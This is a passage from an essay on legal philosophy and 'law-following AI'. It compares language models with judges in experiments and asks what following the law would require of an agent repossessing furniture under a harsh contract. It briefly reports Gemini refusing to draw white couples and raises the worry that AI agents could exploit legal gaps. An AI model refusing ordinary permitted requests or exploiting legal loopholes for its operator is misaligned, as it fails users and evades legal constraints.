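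The story about Figuria tests the claim that wicked statutes cannot be law, but most of positivism's critics accept that they can be. The experiments on breaking rules come closer to what Dworkin and Hart disagreed about, but they show only that moral views influence people's judgments. A juror's dislike of a defendant may also influence the verdict, but that does not make the dislike one of the grounds of the law. The guide dog experiment suggests that at least some of the influence of moral views is like that of the juror's dislike.

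Beliefs about what is legal also influence moral judgments. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*, reports that people judged the same behaviour more harshly after learning that it was illegal. So when people who condemn a statute also deny that it is law, we cannot tell from the correlation alone which opinion produced the other. The experiments that changed only the morality of the conduct are better evidence.

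Philosophers have drawn the most conclusions from the mixed answer, that something is law in a sense but not really. Psychologists find the same pattern with the word "scientist". People say that someone who runs experiments for a living but does not care about the results is a scientist in a sense, but not a true one. They may also say that a police officer who is deeply curious about nature is a true scientist. A concept like this has a factual test and a value-based one, and Jotwell describes it as a third way between positivism and natural law.

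It is less clear that the mixed answer counts against positivism. A laboratory manager can say that a bored researcher is no true scientist while accepting that the researcher is employed as one. Similarly, a positivist can say that the theory is about "law" in the factual sense, and that the other sense expresses an ideal which some laws fail to meet. Natural lawyers will reply that the ideal is part of what law is. People who give the mixed answer have not chosen between these explanations. But they do accept that, in one sense, they can tell that Figuria's marriage ban is law from the fact that the assembly enacted it, without judging whether it is just.

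The mixed answer may also be partly an effect of prompting. Jonathan Phillips and David Plunkett showed that, with enough prompting, people will use the same language about concepts that seem to have only one sense. Flanagan and de Almeida, who report this objection, reply that they prompted people as little as possible and that their three-way question correctly separated words like "artist" from words like "waiter".

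For Hart, the tests of what counts as law are the ones that officials use. Surveying judges in a particular country could therefore help a positivist find out what the law there is, but surveying the public usually could not, even if the answers were reliable. Public opinion is instead evidence about whether Hart has described what most people call law.

If he has not, he needs to explain why they are mistaken, and the experiments provide part of the explanation. People react morally to a case within seconds but rely more on the text when they take longer, and legal experts rely less on their moral views. But nobody rushed the students who judged Figuria's marriage ban, so haste cannot explain why so many of them doubted that it was law.

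## How language models behave when law and moral sympathy diverge

An experiment with American federal judges suggests that, despite their legal training, they are not especially good at setting their moral views aside. When researchers later gave language models the same materials, the models followed the law more closely than the judges had.

### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 32 judges to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The judges had 55 minutes and read briefs about a single, easily understood point of law. A weak precedent supported the lower court's decision for some judges but not others. Some also read about a more sympathetic defendant, though the differences between the defendants had no bearing on the legal issue.

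The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision. Sympathy had a large effect, with the rates at which judges upheld the decision differing by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy, and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. With only about eight judges in each group, a modest effect of precedent could have gone undetected.

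*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The precedent strongly influenced the students and sympathy did not, whereas the judges reacted in the opposite way.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now several generations old. They varied the precedent and the defendant in the same way. The model behaved like the students, and rewording its instructions did not make it act more like a human judge. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules without regard to fairness or sympathy.

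It is hard to say whether this made GPT-4o a better judge than the humans. Posner asked in a 2026 lecture whether anybody would want law students to be judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The precedent in the appeal was deliberately weak, so reacting strongly to it may be a beginner's mistake. On the other hand, none of the main theories of law gives a defendant a better legal case for being likeable. Even for Dworkin, likeability is as legally irrelevant as the restaurant customer's cruelty to a guide dog. So the experiment tests whether a judge is biased, and a follower of Dworkin could pass it as easily as a positivist.

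### A car accident

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a civil case that other researchers had already given to 61 federal judges. As Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, a driver gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in an accident, and the court has to decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The experimenters varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a more flexible standard.

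The judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann 2022) had 50 minutes to decide. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions or that rules constrained them more than standards did, and no evidence that sympathy influenced them. So the large effect of sympathy in the war crimes appeal may not be typical of judges.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, gave the legally correct answer every time. According to Posner's lecture, the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made mistakes about the facts or the law. The follow-up adds a newer model and a larger group of judges, and it suggests a different reason for the gap, since sympathy did not sway these judges. The model's advantage probably came from applying a technical body of law without mistakes.

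A perfect score also makes sense only if every version of the case had one correct answer. That is easy to accept under the fixed rule. For Hart, the flexible standard gives one correct answer only in clear cases. If this case was borderline, a judge who chose the other jurisdiction's law was using discretion and made no mistake.

### A rule's words and its purpose

Ignoring sympathy is different from reading rules literally, which models do not generally do. Guilherme Almeida, who worked on several of the human surveys about rule-breaking, began testing models on similar material in 2023. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2024) repeated eight psychological experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models matched people more closely in some experiments than in others. All four models date from 2023, so the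 results are now mainly of historical interest. The models might also have memorised the human answers, since the original studies were on the internet.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tested that possibility in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, and a version from August 2026 extended the work to 13 models. They wrote new stories to match four published ones, including the one about the restaurant that bans dogs. They gave old or new stories to 115 people and to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, all trained before the new stories were written. Both a rule's words and its purpose influenced every model's judgment about whether somebody had broken it.

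On a scale from 1 to 7, violating a rule's wording raised people's agreement that the rule had been broken by 3.08 points in the old stories but only 2.78 in the new ones. The wording also mattered less in the new stories for every model. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, since the researchers had predicted no difference.

The next experiment used small, cheap models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. The researchers varied the general instructions and reversed the numbers on the answer scale. The models' average answers still rose and fell with people's, with a typical correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. These models were more stable than those whose answers about insurance policies changed when researchers reworded the question, but this test was also easier because the question kept the same meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not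 Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives a reason for caution, reporting that small changes to a moral scenario shifted people's ratings but barely moved those of GPT models.

People rely more on a rule's words when they have time to think. Nunes and colleagues tested whether models do the same by varying how much five models available in July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reasoned before answering. The amount of reasoning made little difference for most of them. Claude Sonnet 5, unlike people, relied less on the rule's words when it reasoned more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of breaking a rule's words fell from 0.79 with little reasoning to 0.69 with a lot.

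These experiments show that current models consider a rule's purpose, but do not show whether they also consider the morality of that purpose. The Irish students in the human study largely ignored a king's purpose when it was evil, but none of the five experiments with models included an evil purpose.

### What models call reasonable

Negligence depends on whether somebody took reasonable care, which is partly a moral question. In a study by Christopher Jaeger, people read about accidents and rated how negligent somebody was for not taking a precaution. Ratings were 4.98 points higher on a 21-point scale when 90 per cent of people took the precaution than when 10 per cent did. They were only 1.1 points higher when the precaution was worth its cost than when it was not, a difference that could have been chance. Legal textbooks, by contrast, emphasise the cost of a precaution and treat common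 practice as mere evidence of what is reasonable.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated the study with seven 2025 models, including GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered as 99 invented people with different ages, incomes and politics. Every story went to a fresh session, so a model could not adjust an answer to fit its earlier ones. Common practice raised the models' ratings by 9.71 points on average, and a low cost raised them by 4.41. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to common practice than to cost.

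The models gave both considerations more weight than people did. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal writing that cost ought to matter, or Jaeger's study may have been too small to detect how much it matters to ordinary people. When the models answered without playing a character, the effect of cost was even larger, at 6.75 points.

A second comparison shows that models can show the same pattern of judgments as people and still disagree with them about a particular case. In a study by Roseanna Sommers, a customer buys something only to earn reward points. In one version the shop assistant lies about what the product is, and in the other about whether it earns points. People thought that the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but also that it left more of the customer's consent intact. Seven of eight models showed the same combination. But people leaned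 towards thinking that the customer had consented after the lie about points, rating consent at 4.72 out of 7, while the models' average of 2.42 was well below the midpoint.

Arbel's last comparison comes closest to separating law from fairness. A salesperson and a flyer promise a customer that there are no fees, but the small print allows a charge of $2.99 for each payment. All eight models rated the charge as more likely to be enforceable than fair, as did ordinary people and respondents from Harvard and Yale law schools. The models therefore do not treat an unfair term as automatically unenforceable. But they were asked what a court would do, so they could answer by predicting judges' decisions, without taking a view on whether unfairness affects what the law is.

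### Why a model might ignore sympathy

It seems unlikely that GPT-4o behaved as it did in the war crimes appeal because it could not recognise moral considerations. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes research in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly better than an expert ethicist's. The model may still have lacked moral judgment in another sense, since it might write good moral advice without letting moral considerations influence its decisions.

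Posner prefers an explanation based on training. Models learn law from the formal reasoning in published opinions, which he calls law's "official story". That reasoning can be misleading. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment wrote about precedent, even though the defendant's character seems to have influenced them more. A model trained on thousands of such opinions would learn that precedent decides cases. Law students read the same opinions, which may be why GPT-4o resembled them.

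If formalism is a style that models learn for the role of judge, they should behave differently in other roles, and there is some evidence that they do. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in controversial criminal cases, giving them different backgrounds and varying the defendant's background and emotional appeals. The simulated jurors' ideology and affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions, and an emotional statement could help or hurt the defendant. Some of this may reflect the models following instructions, since the researchers had told them what sort of people to imitate.

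Newer models can also imitate different kinds of judge. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* tested ten models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 110 divided Supreme Court cases. Without any description of the judge, their answers matched the Court's decision 91 per cent of the time, probably because they had memorised many of the outcomes. Adding a profile of the judge, including views on natural law versus positivism and text versus purpose, made them 31 percentage points better at predicting dissenters' answers and 8 points worse at predicting the majority's. Posner and Saran's instructions had no such effect on GPT-4o. Predicting a judge's decision is a different task from deciding the case, but the result suggests that a model's formalism is not necessarily fixed.

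A model might also follow precedent because its training gave it a moral view of the judge's role. A conscientious human judge may feel sorry for a defendant and still think it unfair to treat likeable people more leniently. In the war crimes appeal, that judge would reach the same decision as someone who had merely learned to imitate judicial opinions. Asking the model to explain its decision would not show whether it held such a view or was only imitating. Posner observes that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, and the judges' written reasons may not be what produced their decisions either.

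A better test would use a moral fact that bears on the principles behind the law, as Elmer Palmer's crime did in *Riggs*. Experimenters could write a pension statute that does not mention beneficiaries who kill the pensioner, and vary whether the beneficiary killed the pensioner. A model that refused to pay the killer would be giving legal effect to a principle rather than applying the words alone. The experimenters would also need a less famous principle than the one in *Riggs*, which appears many times in any current model's training data.

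### When the average answer is wrong

Several of these studies treat human answers as the standard for judging a model. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the average of the judges' criminal sentences as a benchmark, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to the average than the judges did, and the study suggests that models may therefore sentence more accurately. They may at least be more consistent. But if judges generally punish some crime too harshly, a model that matches their average repeats the mistake in every case.

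Reasonable care raises the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure". A model that gave common practice twice as much weight as cost might well have excused the owners. If courts or companies relied on such models, a firm could avoid blame for skipping a cheap precaution as long as its competitors skipped it too, and the precaution would stay uncommon.

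Arbel accepts that simulated opinion suits some legal questions better than others. Consumers' opinions can settle whether an advertisement would mislead them, but not what precautions people ought to take. Arbel thinks a simulation can still help with questions about what people ought to do, because a judge who departs from popular opinion would have to admit it.

The 2026 workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues report doubts about holding AI agents only to a human standard, since they may be able to do better. One proposal would call an AI's conduct unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same thing. This standard would become stricter as drivers or delivery agents became safer, and nobody would have to ask what most people think. But it works only where there are injuries to count, so it can't determine whether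 a punishment is cruel.

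## What "follow the law" would require of an AI under each theory

An AI agent that does whatever its user wants will help with fraud as readily as with bookkeeping, so developers need to give it another standard to follow. One option is a set of ethical values that the developer chooses. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, describes a case where this went wrong. In early 2024, after Google tried to make the people in its AI-generated pictures more varied, its Gemini model drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples. Critics concluded that employees were building their own politics into the product.

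O'Keefe and colleagues think law is a better standard. In a republic it has a stronger claim to legitimacy than any other single source of values, because elected representatives enact it and independent courts check it. People largely agree that law is found in constitutions, statutes, regulations and cases, but they don't agree on where to look for ethics. Legal rules are usually clearer than ethical maxims, and it is easier to tell whether a legal argument is sound. If people still disagree about the law, a court can settle it. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, adds that philosophers can argue forever about whether to divert a runaway trolley, but a court that hears such a case has to decide it. However, the court may decide only after the event, and an agent needs to know beforehand.

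AI agents may also need this constraint more than human officials do. Suppose an American prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent running the prison did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant federal statute allows suits only against a "person" and the state may be immune. The agent also wouldn't fear being sued or jailed. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore make their strongest case for agents that exercise government power. They do not ask agents to obey every law perfectly, and would sometimes allow actions that might turn out to be illegal.

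### Whether following the law avoids moral controversy

The argument from legitimacy works best if an agent can find the law without relying on its developer's moral views. If finding the law takes moral judgment, the agent will get that judgment mostly from training. Aligning an AI to the law would then also mean aligning it to some morality. Google's critics could repeat their complaint and add that the agent presents its moral views as statements of law.

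O'Keefe and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept in a footnote that an agent will need at least "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand the law, and they do not want to stop agents from reasoning morally. Descriptive reasoning presumably means working out what people believe is right, which is enough only if legal words such as "unfair" refer to conventional morality.

Even if the objection is right, telling an AI to follow the law has some advantages over telling it to act ethically. Whether a contract term is unfair is a much narrower question than how to act well, and statutes and precedents rule out many of the possible answers. A court can also correct the AI's mistakes. How much moral judgment the AI still needs depends on which theory of law is right.

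### Collecting under a harsh contract

Suppose a furniture shop sells a customer a bed, a fridge and finally a television on credit over three years. The contract spreads each payment across everything she has bought, so she owns none of it until she has paid for all of it. She has paid $1,700 out of $2,000 when she misses two payments. The shop has told its AI agent to follow the law and to enforce the contract. Enforcing the contract would mean repossessing all three items.

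In this imaginary state, one statute voids "unconscionable" terms in consumer contracts, and another forbids taking goods without a legal right to do so. The state's courts have struck down a hidden interest rate of 300 per cent and let a shop take back a single sofa that the buyer had stopped paying for, but they have never considered a clause like this one. The clause is modelled on a real one in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), which Boeglin cites to show that a term can be common in a trade and still legally objectionable.

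An agent that follows exclusive positivism reads the contract, the statutes and the decisions, and checks that officials treat them as law. It does not ask whether the clause is fair. It finds that the customer owes the missed payments, and that no source settles whether the clause is void. On Raz's view, the statute gives courts a directed power to decide that question by moral reasoning. The agent lacks this power, so its own conclusion that the clause is unconscionable would have no legal effect.

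The agent then has an accurate account of the law, but that account doesn't determine what it should do. If following the law means avoiding whatever the sources clearly forbid, the agent can send the van for the furniture. If it means doing only what the sources clearly allow, the agent must leave the furniture there. The designer has to choose between these instructions because the law doesn't settle which to use. A cautious designer would have the agent demand the missed payments and advise the shop to ask a court about the rest.

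If a statute instead told debt collectors themselves to treat customers fairly, the agent would have to judge what was fair in order to obey, like the delivery agent riding past the playground.

An inclusive positivist's agent must also know whether the state's officials use "unconscionable" to mean what really is unconscionable. If they do, the agent must judge the clause for itself, and if it gets the moral question wrong, it will also get the law wrong. It might consider that the customer had no chance to bargain, that few buyers would understand the clause, and that losing a bed she has nearly paid for is a heavy penalty for two missed payments. The shop could reply that without this security it would not lend to poor customers at all. If the clause really is unconscionable, it is already void and taking the furniture is already illegal, so the agent must refuse.

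Dworkin's agent would look beyond the word "unconscionable" for the principle that best fits and justifies the state's contract law. The principle that people are bound by whatever they sign fits badly, because the courts struck down the hidden interest rate. The principle that courts may undo any bargain between unequal parties also fits badly, because courts enforce such bargains every day. Suppose the two remaining candidates are that signed terms bind people unless the price is extreme, and that signed terms bind people only if they had a fair chance to understand and refuse them. The agent has to decide which is better as political morality. If it chooses the second, it will probably refuse to take the furniture. It might have reached the same result without the statute, as the New Jersey court did when it refused to enforce Chrysler's fine print. On the one-system view, the agent would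 ask what the customer really owes the shop, given what the legislature, the courts and the two parties have done.

An agent that predicts courts needs past decisions and perhaps some information about the judges. Suppose it estimates a 5 per cent chance that the customer would challenge the clause and a 70 per cent chance that a court would then hold it void. The shop's chance of losing in court is 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5 per cent, so Holmes's bad man would take the furniture. A law-following agent should ignore the 5 per cent, because the legality of taking the furniture does not depend on whether the customer can afford a lawyer.

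The agent cannot decide what to do from the remaining 70 per cent alone either. Let *p* be the probability that a court would hold the clause void. Let *H* be how bad it would be to take furniture that the customer had a right to keep, and *C* how bad it would be to leave her with furniture that the shop had a right to take. Holding back is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*H* + *C*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the agent should hold back whenever *p* is above 50 per cent, and if wrongly taking the furniture is three times as bad, whenever *p* is above 25 per cent. The agent cannot get *H* and *C* from court records, because how bad each mistake would be is a moral question.

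A designer could avoid the calculation by telling the agent always to adopt the most likely reading of the law. But Davis (2018) points out in *Law Without Mind* that this rule also needs a moral defence, because judges may share the same errors and prejudices.

### What to do when the law is doubtful

A designer could let the agent rely on its own legal reasoning. The agent would then make any moral judgments the law requires, using the moral views it acquired in training. A lawyer with eccentric views about unconscionability affects only a few clients, but a popular model would apply the same views to every contract it handled.

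Prediction leaves the judgment about the clause to judges and the choice of threshold to designers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that predicting courts may be a reasonable way to act under uncertainty even if Holmes was wrong about what law is, as long as the agent observes limits like those on an Erie guess. They also see a danger in having many agents defer to the same courts. If one trial judge could change how every agent in the country read a statute, people would have strong reasons to pressure that judge, and even an honest judge's unusual opinions would take effect everywhere at once. They propose sending such disputes first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country.

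An agent could also ask a human lawyer. Boeglin describes a procedure, suggested by O'Keefe in 2022, in which the agent never does anything clearly illegal and goes ahead when no legal doubt arises. If an action may be illegal, the agent gives the lawyer all the relevant information without bias and asks what the legal consequences are likely to be. It then weighs those consequences against the benefit to the person it works for.

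The last step fits poorly with *Law-Following AI*. An agent that weighs likely penalties against its employer's gain is close to what the article calls an AI henchman. Taking the furniture carries only a 3.5 per cent risk of losing in court, so an adviser asked only about consequences might well approve it. The agent should instead ask the lawyer whether the clause is void, and the lawyer would then have to judge whether it is unconscionable or predict what a judge would say. The agent would still have to notice that the clause was doubtful and describe it fairly, which takes some understanding of why people might object to it. The cost of legal advice is a smaller problem than it seems, because one opinion would cover every contract with the clause.

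Refusing to act in doubtful cases is probably safe in the furniture example. It would be much less safe for an agent that pays disability benefits, because applicants whose claims raised an unsettled question would get no money. Designers who choose refusal therefore need to decide when doing nothing is the less harmful mistake.

A strict policy of refusal could also stop an agent from doing much. Boeglin notes that the United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, and that nobody obeys all of them. Boeglin suggests that an agent could focus on laws that carry meaningful penalties and that officials regularly enforce. Most people probably do something similar. But an agent that did this might neglect duties that no court will enforce, such as the ministry's duty to record its use of surveillance.

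### Describing the law and taking guidance from it

Davis's theory, which he calls legal dualism, holds that the best account of law, and whether interpreting it requires moral judgment, depend on why someone is interpreting it. Someone who wants to describe the law, or to predict how others will read it, can leave its uncertainties unresolved. For example, an investor considering buying the furniture shop needs to know how courts might treat its contracts and how likely each possibility is. Davis thinks positivism suits this purpose.

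A judge ruling on the clause needs a single answer. Davis thinks that if the sources allow more than one, and the judge has a moral duty to follow the law, the judge may have to ask which reading is morally better. He concludes that a non-positivist account suits people who look to the law for moral guidance.

Like the judge, the shop's agent has to decide, in its case whether to send the van. So on Davis's account, an agent told to follow the law may need moral judgment when one told to summarise the same law would not. Kolt and colleagues observe that most existing tests measure how well models perform legal tasks, and few measure whether agents obey the law while doing other work. A model could pass the first kind of test by listing both readings of the clause, but we still wouldn't know whether it would send the van.

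Legal dualism is less convincing as an account of what law is. For Raz, a judge who reaches a single answer by moral reasoning is making law, and a judge's need for an answer does not show that the law already contained one. Whether the clause is void also should not depend on whether a judge or an investor is asking.

Davis used the theory to argue for keeping human judges. Chief Justice Roberts had told senators that a judge's job, like a baseball umpire's, is to call balls and strikes. Davis replied that if this were the whole job, computers would eventually do it better. But he doubted that computers could make moral judgments.

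One reason he gave was that programmers could not supply the correct moral principles, because people disagree about what they are. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 26 per cent leaned towards theories based on duty, 24 per cent towards consequences, 18 per cent towards virtue, and the rest towards something else. He also argued that a machine that learned from human decisions could not distinguish those made for moral reasons from those made out of self-interest or prejudice. And if machines replaced all judges, they would have no new human decisions to learn from, so their judgments would slowly get worse.

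Some of these doubts have not held up well. Davis wrote in 2018 that AI had not learned to make arguments that would persuade a moral philosopher, but even GPT-4o's moral reasoning has since compared well with an expert ethicist's. Models learned to reason about morality from enormous amounts of text, without anyone first settling which principles are correct. Davis's worry about prejudice has held up better, because human writing contains plenty of prejudice that a model can learn.

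Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, suggested that moral judgment may require a first-person point of view, which involves such things as consciousness and free will, and that AI may be incapable of having one. He presented this as the beginning of an argument, not a proof. Better performance cannot refute this doubt, since a machine might give excellent moral answers without experiencing anything. But it matters less once the answers are good, because the customer with the bed needs the agent to reach the right conclusion, and it makes little difference to her whether the agent experiences anything in doing so.

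In a footnote to the 2018 article, Davis suggests that people might not let AI systems serve as judges, however good their decisions were, for much the same reason that they might not let them vote. This reason for keeping AI out of the courtroom may last longer, but it has less force against an agent that decides whether to send a van, because the agent's interpretation of the clause binds nobody.

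Davis also considered dividing Dworkin's two tests, with machines judging fit and people judging justification. He admitted in 2019 that the two are hard to separate. For example, a judge needs a view about justification to decide whether a statute's history should count when measuring fit.

### Law as a minimum

Boeglin wants developers to use law for more than prohibitions. Contract law supplies default terms for matters the parties did not discuss, and an AI assistant could use similar defaults when a user's request leaves something out. But Boeglin accepts that legal reasoning depends on moral standards from outside the law, and that the law sometimes gives no answer. An agent in that position could look for deeper principles in the law, as Hercules does, switch to an ethical theory such as utilitarianism, or defer to a human, usually the one it works for. Deferring would work badly in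 the furniture case, because the agent would be asking the shop whether the shop's own contract was fair.

Kolt and colleagues call this field legal alignment. It includes designing AI to obey legal rules, having it interpret its instructions the way lawyers interpret texts, and borrowing legal structures such as an agent's duty of loyalty. They deliberately take no side between Hart, Dworkin and Raz. Neutrality is reasonable for a research programme, but whoever builds the shop's agent has to decide what it will do when no court has ruled, and the theories imply different choices. They also describe law as a lower bound for safe and ethical AI, and say that other moral constraints should supplement it.

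Wicked laws are one reason to want those other constraints. Bentham wanted citizens who recognised a bad law to decide what to do about it, but an agent whose only instruction is to follow the law cannot make that decision. A positivist's agent in 1850 would have identified the Fugitive Slave Act as valid law and helped to catch people who had escaped from slavery. An agent that accepted the one-system view could have refused on the ground that the Act created no genuine duty. It would have needed sound moral judgment to see this, and an agent with worse judgment could use the same reasoning to disregard a good law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues base their case on democratic legitimacy and acknowledge that an AI that rigorously obeyed an autocracy's laws could become a tool of repression.

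AI companies already combine law with other standards. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws, according to Kolt and colleagues. It ranks the models' rules in a "chain of command". It also includes moral principles such as upholding fairness, but gives only a few short examples of what that involves. Anthropic's original constitution for its model Claude included principles drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The 2026 revision no longer draws on those texts and is meant to give more guidance about what Claude should do when its values conflict.

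An instruction to comply with applicable laws does not settle the furniture case, because the dispute is over whether any law applies to the clause. A separate moral principle could settle it. A model that found no law against taking the bed might still refuse because taking it would be unfair, and it could say so without claiming that the clause was void. But the developer would then be choosing the values, a concern that led O'Keefe and colleagues to prefer law.

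### Whether most questions are easy

A defender of law-following AI can reply that untested clauses are rare. An agent usually needs to know only something like the speed limit, a filing deadline or whether a payment is due. Boeglin argues that lawyers agree about what is legal far more than people agree about what is ethical, and cites figures showing that American appeals courts uphold over 90 per cent of the trial court decisions they review.

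That figure is hard to interpret. Appeal courts often defer to trial judges, especially on the facts, so they uphold some decisions they would not have made themselves. But appeals overrepresent disputed questions, so agreement about legal questions in general may be higher.

The reply is surely right about routine work. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 accounts and only 100 of them raise a doubtful point. Followers of Raz and followers of Dworkin could use the same agent for the other 9,900 accounts, and it could handle them without making a moral judgment.

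The agent must still pick out the 100 doubtful cases. *Riggs* would have looked easy to someone who read only the statute of wills. But it takes less moral judgment to notice that a case is doubtful than to decide it. The agent can learn from complaints and lawsuits that people think a clause is unfair, without working out whether they are right.

A more serious difficulty is that doubtful cases do not arise at random, because a shop that wants as much as it can legally get has a reason to write contracts close to the limits of the law. If it puts the same untested clause in every contract, all 10,000 accounts are doubtful. *Law-Following AI* raises a similar worry about AI agents themselves, which may find and exploit gaps in the law before legislators can close them.
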